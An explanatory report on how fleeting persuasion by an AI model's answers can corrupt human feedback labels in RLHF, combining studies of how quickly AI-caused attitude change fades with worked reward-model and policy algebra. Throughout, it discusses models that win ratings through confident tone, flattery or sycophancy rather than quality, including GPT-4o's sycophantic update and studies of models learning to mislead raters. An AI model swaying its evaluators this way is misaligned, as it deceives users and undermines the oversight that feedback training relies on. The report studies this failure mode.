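# Why short-lived attitude change may still be enough to corrupt a feedback signal

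## The argument, the reply and how human feedback trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' output. Developers use it on the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People read a model's answers and record which ones they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. The method works to the extent that these judgments reflect the quality of the answers, but they may also reflect flattery, a confident tone, or a description that makes a poor option sound good. In this report, *sway* means a shift in someone's judgment that is caused by the model's output but not by the quality of that output.

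In experiments on political and social attitudes, most of the change caused by a conversation with an AI system fades within months. An optimist can conclude that people remain able to correct these systems. But rating a response takes only a moment, and a change in attitude needs to last only that long to affect the training data.

### From a rating to a trained model

The best-known description of the procedure comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. After a preliminary stage in which the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote, it goes like this:

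1. The model produces several outputs for the same prompt.
2. An *evaluator*, meaning a person whose judgment of an output goes into training, reads the outputs and rates them. The InstructGPT evaluators ranked between four and nine at a time.
3. The developer stores the judgment as a *label*. A ranking of nine outputs breaks down into 36 labels of the form "this one beats that one".
4. The developer fits a *reward model* to the labels. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a number that predicts how evaluators would rate the output.
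5. The developer updates the *policy*, the model in training, so that its outputs earn higher numbers from the reward model. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.
6. The updated policy produces new outputs, and evaluators can rate those in turn.

No human reads anything in step 5. For InstructGPT, that step ran on about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model did all the scoring in place of the evaluators, who had given their opinions earlier. Practice varies most in step 6. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the cycle "can be iterated continuously", but most of their comparisons came from the early, imitation-trained model, and only some came from a policy that had already been through step 5.

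The *feedback signal* consists of the labels and any reward computed from them. A developer can also skip the reward model and train on the labels directly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using an algorithm that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each conversation. They collected ratings of the current policy's conversations, updated the policy, and repeated the process. Other language models simulated the users, so the setup illustrates the loop but doesn't show how real people rate conversations.

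Human feedback can come from hired contractors or from ordinary users. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, picked them with a screening test, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors mostly judged answers to somebody else's question. An ordinary user who presses thumbs-up is judging an answer to their own question, with no instructions and often with something at stake. Firms still have good reasons to want user ratings. As Williams and colleagues point out, these ratings cost the firm nothing, track the satisfaction that it sells, and allow a model to adapt to each person.

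Companies do train models on feedback from users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. Some products collect feedback without a rating button. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses a programmer's acceptance or rejection of a suggested edit as the label (Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, 2025).

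### The optimist's argument

Spelled out as premises, the case for not worrying runs:

1. The persuasive effect of an AI system's output fades.
2. As it fades, people return to their own views.
3. Having returned, they notice what they wrongly approved, and correct it.

From these it would follow that sway does no lasting harm to human control over AI systems.

Premise 1 has direct evidence behind it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, went back to their participants five to ten months after conversations about British policy and found about 14% of the original effect remaining. (That share is the *retention*: how much of an immediate effect is still measurable after a stated time.)

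Premise 2 is a slightly different claim. These experiments compare the average attitude of people who talked to a persuader with the average of people who did not. The gap between the groups can close even if some individuals have moved for good in one direction and some in the other. Premise 2 therefore needs a separate argument, and Stafford supplies one in *Language models are persuasive*, a newsletter essay of December 2025. Commenting on two earlier studies of political persuasion, he writes that the measured shifts "might not last that long", and that whatever first led someone to a belief will probably reassert itself once the conversation is over. People who hear one side of an argument will also hear the other.

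Stafford's support for premise 3 is looser. He expects people to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable, and he trusts discussion, the media, fact-checkers and plain facts to pull opinion back towards the truth. He is writing about public debate and doesn't discuss raters or training. A brief search of research preprints found nobody else who applies the fading of persuasion to training feedback, but it didn't cover blogs or forums, where someone may well have done so. For now, the full argument is a reconstruction that can't be attributed to any named author.

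The closest argument comes from Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), in which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argued that a model has a harder time gaming its reward with real users than with a simulated benchmark, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving. But this argument relies on users being hard to fool in the first place, rather than on users recovering after they have been fooled.

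Premise 3 is also the weakest part of the argument, even before considering the timing of ratings. The optimist needs people who return to an old rating with a clear head to notice that it was a mistake. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people compare unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped some of their stated preferences. Participants failed to detect 91% of the swaps. The experiment did not test the ability the optimist needs, but it makes it hard to assume that evaluators keep close track of what they approved.

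A voter who changes her mind about a policy has corrected her opinion, but an evaluator who changes her mind leaves the old label in a database, where somebody has to find it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) report that the datasets open to outside analysis usually contain the prompt, the outputs, the choice and often the time. An identifier for the rater may be missing, and the rater's state of mind or earlier reading is almost never recorded. The paper is about stress among annotators and presents a hypothesis with no data yet, but the same information is missing whatever influenced the judgment.

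### The reply, in two claims

A man buys a vacuum cleaner after ten minutes with a charming salesman. On his way out, he presses the smiling face on the feedback tablet by the door. At home he finds that the machine cleans carpet badly, and by the weekend he no longer believes what the salesman told him, but his rating is still in the shop's records. If the shop bases bonuses on these ratings, the salesman will keep selling the same way.

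Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, ran something close to this as an experiment. They recruited 200 people online to shop for products whose features only a chatbot could see. Each participant asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot's service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their original requirements, and participants rated the service again. A rating given after the evaluator knows how the advice turned out is called a *hindsight rating*.

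For a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the average rating on a five-point scale was 3.74 at first and 2.65 later. The regret rate, measured by letting buyers return the item, was 64%. A second chatbot, trained on feedback given with some knowledge of outcomes, scored 3.69 at first and 3.71 later. The two chatbots' immediate ratings were nearly the same, so a developer who saw only those would have had, if anything, a slight reason to prefer the worse chatbot.

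There is a catch in using this against the optimist, though. The ratings dropped as soon as participants saw the outcomes, within the same session. No charm had time to wear off. What corrected these shoppers was new information, whereas the persuasion experiments measure fading, and the man with the vacuum cleaner had the benefit of both. (Also, a language model stood in for the human raters when Liang and colleagues trained the two chatbots. The people came in only to test them.)

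The reply to the optimist makes two separate claims, which need separate names.

**The timing claim:** sway need only last until *labeling time*, the moment at which the evaluator gives the judgment.

**The renewal claim:** *re-exposure*, meaning further contact with outputs that push the evaluator in the same direction, makes up for fading.

The timing claim can hold where the renewal claim fails, though the two are easy to confuse because both answer the same opponent. Suppose a thousand evaluators each read one answer, rate it two minutes later, and never encounter the model again. The answer sways all of them, but the effect is completely gone by the next morning, and without re-exposure nothing renews it. Premises 1 and 2 are then true of every evaluator. The developer still has a thousand bad labels, no matter how long the effect lasted, and the reward model learns from all of them.

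The timing claim is only that, if an output sways its evaluator, the slow fading of that effect gives no protection at the moment of rating. Showing that evaluators are swayed at all takes evidence about people who rate outputs. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the people who audit AI systems as possible targets of persuasion, but their participants were members of the public talking about policy.

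Several authors have made arguments close to the timing claim that don't depend on how long persuasion lasts. In each case the problem is that the rating comes before the consequences. Williams and colleagues list "myopia" among the reasons for bad feedback, meaning that a user approves now and the harm shows up later. Liang and colleagues argue that an evaluator who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort the prediction. OpenAI conceded in a statement of 29 April 2025, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

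The renewal claim is instead an objection to premise 2. If it holds, evaluators who keep using a model may never return to their own views, in which case they can't catch the errors. It would also make *carry-over* possible, where the lingering influence of earlier outputs affects how evaluators rate a later, different one. This is an empirical question, and people who talk to a model often may instead learn to discount it, as Stafford expects. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects they measured.

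### Three durations

Which side is right in a given case depends on how long the attitude change lasts, how soon the evaluator gives the label after reading, and how long it is before someone checks the result.

Sway fades gradually, so its duration is best described as a rate of decay. Suppose, for illustration, that it halves every ten minutes, which is far faster than in the persuasion experiments. An evaluator who gives the label three minutes after reading still has about 81% of the sway. If it halves every day, the figure is 99.9%. Fading alone would have to happen within minutes to keep sway from affecting the labels.

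Evaluators usually give their ratings within minutes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), paid evaluators had three minutes for each question-and-answer item and used all of them. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and they expect this delay to grow as models take on longer tasks and users come back to judge finished work. A longer delay would improve ratings in general, but mostly because users could then see whether the work does what it should. An effect that takes weeks to fade would still have barely weakened after an hour.

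The time until a check varies far more. OpenAI finished rolling out its GPT-4o update on a Friday, could see by Sunday that the model was too eager to please, and began a full rollback on Monday. But the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to train the update were given before its release, and a trial with a small group of users had produced favorable results. At Cursor a new version can ship every five hours, so a person who regrets an approval the next day may be several versions too late to stop the model from training on it. Other providers have had more time, since Jain wrote in September 2025 that most of them trained on fixed datasets or paid labelers and released a new model every few months.

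The optimist is fully right only if the sway fades before the evaluator rates. If the evaluator rates while swayed and the check comes after the sway has faded, the label is wrong but the checker can judge clearly. The outcome then depends on whether the correction reaches the label or the model that learned from it. If the same evaluator does the check while still swayed, they will tend to approve the mistake again. Re-exposure makes this more common because it prolongs the sway. A checker who never read the persuasive output was never swayed by it, so the rate of fading doesn't matter for that person.

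## How quickly attitude change caused by AI fades

To measure how much of an attitude change lasts, researchers ask people for their opinion before a conversation, right after it, and again weeks or months later, each time comparing their answers with those of a control group.

### Political opinions after one month and after ten

The longest follow-up of this kind for AI comes from a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, for a median of 14 minutes, with either an AI model or a human persuader, who might be an ordinary survey worker, a champion debater or a professional fundraiser. The control group instead chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. In September 2026 the researchers invited everybody back, and 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 participants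 rated the same positions again, typically ten months later in the first two experiments and five months later in the third.

Right after the conversation, the AI models had moved opinion by 12.9 points. At follow-up, 1.9 points remained, or about 14%. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining AI effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the share retained could be as low as 3% or as high as 26%. This makes it hard to say whether AI persuasion fades proportionally more slowly than human persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues had a reason to expect AI persuasion to fade faster. A persuader that answers within a second, at length, leaves people little time to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last. But the estimated AI effect kept at least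 as large a share of its size as the human one.

The effect on behavior didn't last either. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking with an AI model raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, and talking with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the participants received another £1 and the same choice, and neither effect was detectable.

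The researchers preregistered their main experiments but not this follow-up, and nearly a third of the people in the attitude experiments did not return for it. However, people returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI model or to a human, and AI's lead over the humans remained after the researchers adjusted for dropout.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them. A month later, they recontacted participants who had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% of the immediate effect remained for one chat and 42% for another.

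In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) chose a harder target, opinions of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that campaigned for one of the two. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points towards him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that roughly one third of the shift remained after a month. That is close to the share for policy issues, although the initial shift here was several times smaller.

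Before the ten-month study, the longest follow-up that Hackenburg and colleagues know of was two months, in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). GPT-4 argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed, and, as the title indicates, the drop in belief lasted. But a conspiracy theory is a claim of fact, and someone who has learned why it is false may have less reason to drift back to their old view than someone who has heard a good argument for a tax.

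### Morals and humility after two weeks

Three recent studies went back to their participants after two weeks, and their authors report little fading or none at all.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people work through 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot argued from fixed moral rules with half of them, and from whatever produced the best overall outcome with the other half. The researchers used each person's verdicts to calculate how strongly they leaned towards rules and how strongly towards outcomes. The two groups had scored about the same a week before the session. Immediately after it, their scores were far apart, with each group leaning towards its own chatbot's ethics, and the scores still differed two weeks later.

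Lyu and colleagues describe this as "only slight decay", which seems generous. The gap between the groups in rule-based leaning fell from 0.90 standard deviations to 0.53, and the gap in outcome-based leaning fell from 0.98 to 0.73. That is a retention of 59% and 74%. For comparison, a political effect that keeps 39% of its size over a month, at a constant rate, would keep about 64% over two weeks. So these moral judgments may have been fading about as fast as the political opinions did. (This experiment had no group without a chatbot, so the gap reflects the combined pull of both chatbots, and the effect of either one alone is harder to read.)

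In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied only 53 people, 47 of whom returned for the follow-up. Participants rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with 26 participants, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67.

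Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle, regression to the mean could also explain the lasting change. People who happen to give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has talked to them in between. This change wouldn't fade, because there's nothing to wear off. The control scenarios, which participants discussed with a neutral chatbot, don't rule this out. Their average rating barely moved, but it started near the middle of the scale, where drift from the two ends would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses did rule it out. Right after the conversation, the chatbot had also slightly shifted how much punishment participants wanted overall, but this shift had disappeared by the follow-up.

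Of the three studies, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) best shows an absence of fading. Of its 400 participants, 346 completed every stage. GPT-4.1 spent 12 minutes teaching half the participants about intellectual humility, which means recognizing that one's own beliefs could be wrong, and asked them to apply it to situations of their own. The others talked with it about topics such as firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs. The lesson raised scores on a seven-point questionnaire by 0.187 points relative to the control group, and the difference was still 0.187 two weeks later.

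Even here, the estimate of how much the effect changed has a margin of about 0.09 points either way, so the data are compatible with a loss of nearly half the effect. The conversation was also more like a class than an attempt to persuade. Participants learned that humble people reconsider their opinions, then reported on a questionnaire that they do this themselves.

### Survey texts and campaign advertising

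Before chatbots arrived, political scientists studied how quickly attitude change fades, using short texts and advertising. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) pooled 18 experiments with 60 comparisons between people who read something and people who didn't. When he questioned participants again about ten days later, about half of the effect remained on average.

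Earlier results varied widely. Coppock cites an experiment by de Vreese in which news coverage of political strategy raised readers' cynicism by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was only 0.02 a week later. He also cites one by Tewksbury and colleagues in which two versions of a news story left readers 24.1 percentage points apart on whether to regulate hog farms, and 25.2 points apart three weeks later.

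Coppock's explanation starts from a simple model of opinion. A person has several considerations in mind, *c*, gives each of them a weight, *w*, and answers a survey question with the weighted sum:

opinion = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …

A text can change a reader's answer by *framing*, which gives more weight to a familiar consideration, or by supplying *information*, which adds a new one. Coppock expected weights to return to their earlier levels sooner than new considerations disappear, and his experiments supported this, with the effects of information lasting longer than those of framing.

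Conversational AI mostly persuades with information. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models were instructed to argue this way and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Their effects should be among the more durable ones, according to Coppock's account. An answer that wins over an evaluator with flattery or a confident tone adds no new consideration, so its effect might well fade faster, though none of these studies tested that.

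*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) reports the fastest fading. It matched the volume of campaign advertising in each media market with surveys of voters. In the 2000 presidential election, an advertisement lost half its effect in about four days, though some effect remained after six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, advertisements lost half their effect in one to two days.

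Hill and colleagues also looked at county-level votes in 2000 and found that these short-lived effects carried over into them, much as the timing claim implies for labels. About half of the advertising effect that remained on Election Day came from advertisements in the last week.

### A fast drop and a slow tail

The main figures are easier to compare side by side:

| Study | What people saw or did | Delay | Share of the effect left |
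|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | Presidential campaign advertising | 4 days | about 50% |
| Coppock | Short texts in surveys | about 10 days | about 50% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral dilemmas with a chatbot | 2 weeks | 59% and 74% |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral scenarios with a chatbot | 2 weeks | no fading found |
| Mahjabin and Baten | A lesson in humility from a chatbot | 2 weeks | no fading found |
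| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political chat with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Chat about Trump or Harris | 1 month | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political chat with AI models | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political chat with human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5% (not distinguishable from zero) |

The one-month and ten-month figures for political chats don't fit a constant rate of fading. If an effect kept 39% of its size each month, the midpoint of the 2025 results, less than 0.01% of it would remain after ten months, but the actual figure was 14%. A constant rate that left 14% after ten months would leave 82% after one.

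A curve that passes through both figures has to drop fast and then flatten out. For example:

*R*(*t*) = 0.14 + 0.86 × 2^(−*t*/17)

Here *R* is the retention and *t* is the number of days. In this curve, 14% of the effect is permanent and the rest halves every 17 days, which leaves 39% after 30 days and 14% after ten months. Many other curves would fit these two points equally well, including some in which the remaining effect keeps slowly shrinking, so the formula is only an illustration.

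The mismatch could also arise because the figures come from different experiments, with different models, instructions and issues. The 2025 study assigned one of eight persuasion strategies at random, whereas the models in the 2026 study all relied on information, the most persuasive of the eight. If the effects of information last longer, as Coppock found, those in the 2026 study may have faded more slowly from the start, and the tail could be partly an artifact of comparing the two studies.

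The advertising data avoid this problem because they come from a single election. If the effect had a constant half-life of four days, less than a tenth of a percent of it would survive six weeks, and Hill and colleagues would not have detected it. They did find a surviving effect, so the curve has a tail, at least for advertising.

Hill and colleagues explain why some attitude change fades and some lasts by describing two ways of forming an opinion. Most people form an opinion when asked for it, from whatever they can remember, and it lasts about as long as the memory. Others judge each message as it arrives and store an updated opinion, which can outlast their memory of the message. Hill and colleagues cite an experiment by Chong and Druckman on attitudes to urban growth that fits this account. Three weeks after participants read strong arguments, the effect had largely faded in most of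 them but persisted in the few who were most inclined to think hard about arguments.

Average retention doesn't show how the lasting effect is spread across people. If it is 14%, everyone might keep a small part of the effect, or one person in seven might keep all of it and still approve the same mistake as readily as at first. Coppock gives the example of a sample in which half the people shift at once and then shift back, while the other half shift only later. Average retention is then 100%, even though everyone who shifted at first has shifted back.

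### The figure that matters for a label

Studies of how quickly attitude change fades grew out of a worry that survey experiments measure effects too brief to matter. Coppock quotes Gaines, Kuklinski and Quirk, who wrote that for politics the relevant periods are "measured in weeks, or months, not minutes". The relevant period for a feedback label, though, is minutes.

These studies measure the "immediate" effect a short time after exposure. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated the policy again once the conversation was over. In Coppock's experiments, most people spent between 5 and 10 minutes on the entire first survey, including the text and the questions about it. An evaluator who reads an answer and then rates it does so after about the same delay. So if the comparison with political opinions holds at all, the 12.9 points apply to the label, not the 1.9.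 Attitude change that wears off in the first moments after reading is no reason to expect a smaller effect on the label, since it had gone before the researchers took their first measurement.

The immediate shift can be large enough to reverse a judgment, and a thumbs-up records only whether the judgment was favorable. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

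Less is known about labels that users give an hour or a day later. None of the AI studies here measured attitudes between the end of the session and two weeks later. With a half-life of one day, the shortest in the advertising data, 97% of an effect would remain after an hour and half would remain after a day. But the effect could fade faster than that at first, and these experiments would have missed it.

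The immediate effect may also be partly politeness, since participants can often guess what result the researchers hope for, and some may try to provide it. Coppock lists this among the possible reasons why effects fade, since the pressure is gone by the follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues answer that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as people saying what they think researchers want to hear. That is a fair defense of the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't cover the 11 points that disappeared. If some of those were politeness, the models changed people's real opinions by less than 12.9 points.

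### From opinions about policy to ratings of answers

The political experiments measured opinions about policies and candidates, which the models had instructions to change. A model answering a question about a spreadsheet has no such instructions, and its evaluator isn't forming a political opinion. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which could have made them more wary.

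An evaluator may also read a single answer without arguing back, but most of the persuasive effect seems to remain. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message from GPT-4o changed people's attitudes about 70% as much as a conversation with it did.

The closest thing to a label in these experiments is a set of ratings from the 2026 study, in which participants judged their conversation partner right after the chat, including how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned from it. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. People can evidently misjudge the quality of what they have just read, as well as the policy it was about. But the follow-up survey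 asked about the policies again, not the partner, so we don't know whether participants would have rated their partner lower ten months later.

It's also unclear whether the effect of persuasion on a rating would fade as quickly as its effect on a political opinion. After a conversation about taxes or immigration, people can return to the view they held before, and they keep hearing about the subject. An evaluator who reads an unfamiliar answer often has no earlier opinion of it. Hill and colleagues make a similar point about laboratory studies with invented candidates, where every participant is open to persuasion because nobody starts with a preference. A rating could therefore be easier to sway than a political opinion, and slower to recover. But the evaluator may forget the answer by the next day and no longer have an opinion of it.

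Measuring this directly would be difficult. Coppock left experiments with hypothetical candidates out of his collection because it makes no sense to ask people ten days later whether they prefer Candidate A unless they read about him again, which repeats the treatment. Similarly, finding out whether an evaluator still likes a model's answer requires showing it to them again, which may sway them a second time.

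## How a momentary judgment becomes a lasting training signal

The usual method of turning labels into a reward doesn't account for evaluators later changing their minds. Its formula is simple enough to work through by hand. If we add sway over the evaluator to the formula, we can calculate when a passing impression would push a model towards worse answers.

### From comparisons to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each answer a hidden score, its reward *r*. The chance that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

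P(A beats B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer wins 73% of comparisons if its reward is higher by 1 unit, 88% if by 2 units, and 98% if by 4 units.

A developer starts from the other end, with the evaluators' choices but no rewards. Training a reward model is then a form of logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. It adjusts the rewards until the win rates they predict match the win rates in the dataset, in the description given by *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025). If A won a share *p* of its comparisons with B, the gap that fits best is

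*r*(A) − *r*(B) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A win rate of 73% therefore corresponds to a reward gap of 1 unit. The labels determine only gaps, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

### Adding sway

All of this assumes that evaluators choose by quality. To drop that assumption, let *q* be the score an evaluator would give an answer with a clear head, and let *s* be the sway that the answer exerts at labeling time. The chance that A wins becomes

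P(A beats B) = σ([*q*(A) + *s*(A)] − [*q*(B) + *s*(B)])

Other authors have added a similar term to the model for different reasons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the reward depend on the evaluator's state of mind, and Liang and colleagues let it depend on the beliefs that remained after a conversation. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), evaluators see only part of what a system did and judge it by what they believe happened. Under the paper's assumptions, training on unlimited comparisons produces the policy that is best according to those beliefs, which may not be the best policy. More data doesn't help, because each new label contains the same mistake.

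Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a question about whether two medicines are safe to take together. Answer A is correct but somewhat hedged, while answer B is wrong but sounds very confident. If tone didn't sway evaluators, they would rate A 1 unit higher, and A would win 731 of 1,000 comparisons. But if B's confident tone adds 1.5 units to its rating at labeling time, the difference becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and A wins only 378. A reward model trained on these comparisons learns a gap of log(378/622), or about −0.5, so it ranks the wrong answer higher.

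The reward model can't separate the 1 from the 1.5, because the labels depend only on the total. The labels would be the same if there were no sway and B really were better by half a unit.

By the next morning the sway has worn off. If the evaluators compared the two answers again, they would choose A 73% of the time. But the data won't show this recovery unless someone collects and stores the new labels. The formula uses only the value of *s* at labeling time.

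A would win most of the original comparisons only if the sway dropped below 1 unit before the evaluators gave their ratings. That takes almost six minutes if the sway halves every ten minutes, and 14 hours if it halves every day.

A reward model also applies what it has learned to answers that nobody has rated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that if the winning answers in many comparisons share a confident tone, the model may learn to give that tone a higher reward in general. A judgment that a rater has since abandoned can then affect how the model scores answers to unrelated questions.

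### From rewards to a policy

The next step can make a modest bias in the reward much larger. The standard objective is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the *reference policy*, the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy.

To find the best policy, consider moving a little probability from answer A to answer B. The policy gains *r*(B) − *r*(A) in reward, but the penalty changes too, by an amount that depends on how much each answer's probability has already grown or shrunk. At the optimum the two effects cancel for every pair of answers. This happens when

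π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

where π(*y*) is the probability that the policy gives answer *y*, and π_ref(*y*) is the probability under the reference policy. For two answers, the odds of B against A are their original odds times exp([*r*(B) − *r*(A)]/β). (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this number, so in their paper a larger β means stronger optimization.)

In the example, the reward model puts B ahead by 0.5. If the reference policy was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the trained policy favors the wrong answer by exp(5), or about 148 to 1. Evaluators preferred that answer in 62% of comparisons, and the policy gives it 99.3% of the time. The result depends heavily on β, and 0.1 is only a value chosen for illustration:

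| β | Without sway, the correct answer leads by | With sway, the wrong answer leads by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 148 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 to 1 | 148 to 1 |

The effect also depends on how often the reference policy gave the wrong answer. The same training would raise a rate of 1% to 60%, but a rate of one in a million to only about one in 6,700. Shapira and colleagues show that, in general, a biased reward hardly changes how often a behavior occurs if the original model almost always or almost never behaved that way.

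These figures rest on Shapira and colleagues' assumptions of unlimited data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. In practice, developers fit a reward model to a limited number of comparisons and often fall short of the optimum. The real odds could therefore be far less extreme than 148 to 1, though training would still push the policy towards the wrong answer.

Training directly on the labels, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to do this, assumes the same Bradley–Terry model of choices and the same optimal policy. *BA-DPO* (2026) sets out the algebra, which replaces the reward with the policy's own probabilities. If a developer used DPO to train on the example's labels with the same β, the optimum would again be 148 to 1.

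### When the argument fails

If the sway is smaller than the difference in quality, the reward model still ranks the better answer first. If B's tone were worth 0.6 units instead of 1.5, for example, A would win 60% of comparisons and receive the higher reward. With β at 0.1, training would push the policy toward the correct answer, favoring it by about 55 to 1. The sway would still do harm, because without it the odds would have been 22,026 to 1.

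How much protection this offers depends on how well evaluators can judge quality, because what matters is the difference in quality they would see between the answers if nothing swayed them. On a question they can't check, that difference may be close to zero, and then even a slight sway decides which answer ranks higher. A confident tone may do little for an answer that is obviously wrong, but it may help a lot when only a specialist would notice the error.

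Sway can also average out if it pushes different evaluators in different directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare shifts of this kind to ordinary noise, whose influence tends to shrink as labels accumulate. But some distortion can remain. Suppose half the evaluators feel a push of 1.5 units towards B and the other half an equal push towards A. Then A wins 38% of comparisons in the first half and 92% in the second, or 65% overall. The reward model still ranks A higher, but it learns a gap of 0.62 instead of 1, and more labels from the same mix of people won't bring the gap back to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the wider point that a single score pooled from many evaluators' choices depends on how the developer collected those choices, and doesn't represent a neutral human preference.

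A headache or a bad mood is likely to average out in this way because it has nothing to do with which answer someone is reading. Sway is less likely to average out because it comes from the answer itself, and everyone who reads B reads the same confident sentences. Some people will resist them, and a few may find them off-putting, but there is no reason to expect the reactions to cancel out.

Swaying only some of the evaluators can be enough. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the average effect on the labels as *f* × δ, where *f* is the share of labels affected and δ is the change in the win rate among those labels. In the example, δ is about 35 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of the evaluators would have to be swayed before B won most comparisons. When the two answers are equally good, a much smaller share is enough. In one of their own illustrations, which uses invented numbers,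 a shift of 15 points in a fifth of the labels raises an answer's win rate from 50% to 53%. The reward model then learns a reward gap of 0.12, which at a β of 0.1 would make the policy favor that answer by more than 3 to 1. Hiring more evaluators would let the developer estimate the gap more precisely but wouldn't shrink it.

Finally, sway has no effect if it is equal on both answers. If A is written as confidently as B, each gains 1.5 units, the gains cancel, and A again wins 73% of the time. *BA-DPO* describes an earlier model of biased evaluators in which an evaluator's bias towards one group of items also cancels when both items belong to the same group. Goodwill left over from an earlier conversation would cancel too, if it made an evaluator equally generous to both answers.

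A reward model therefore learns to favor persuasive answers from comparisons between a more persuasive answer and a less persuasive one. Shapira and colleagues make this argument about agreement with the user, and they add that counting wins can be misleading because the average reward depends on the average log-odds of winning. If the persuasive answer wins 55% of the time in nine comparisons and 1% of the time in a tenth, where its error is glaring, the average log-odds is about −0.28. Persuasive answers then earn a lower reward on average, even though evaluators usually preferred them in nine of the ten comparisons.

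That should comfort the optimist, but only under weak optimization. A policy under strong pressure concentrates on the answers with the highest rewards, and the average matters less. Shapira and colleagues show that a few answers with very high rewards can then reverse the result, even when answers of that type do badly on average. (When they tested public reward models, roughly 30–40% of the prompts containing a user's mistake had a higher average reward for agreeing than for correcting it.)

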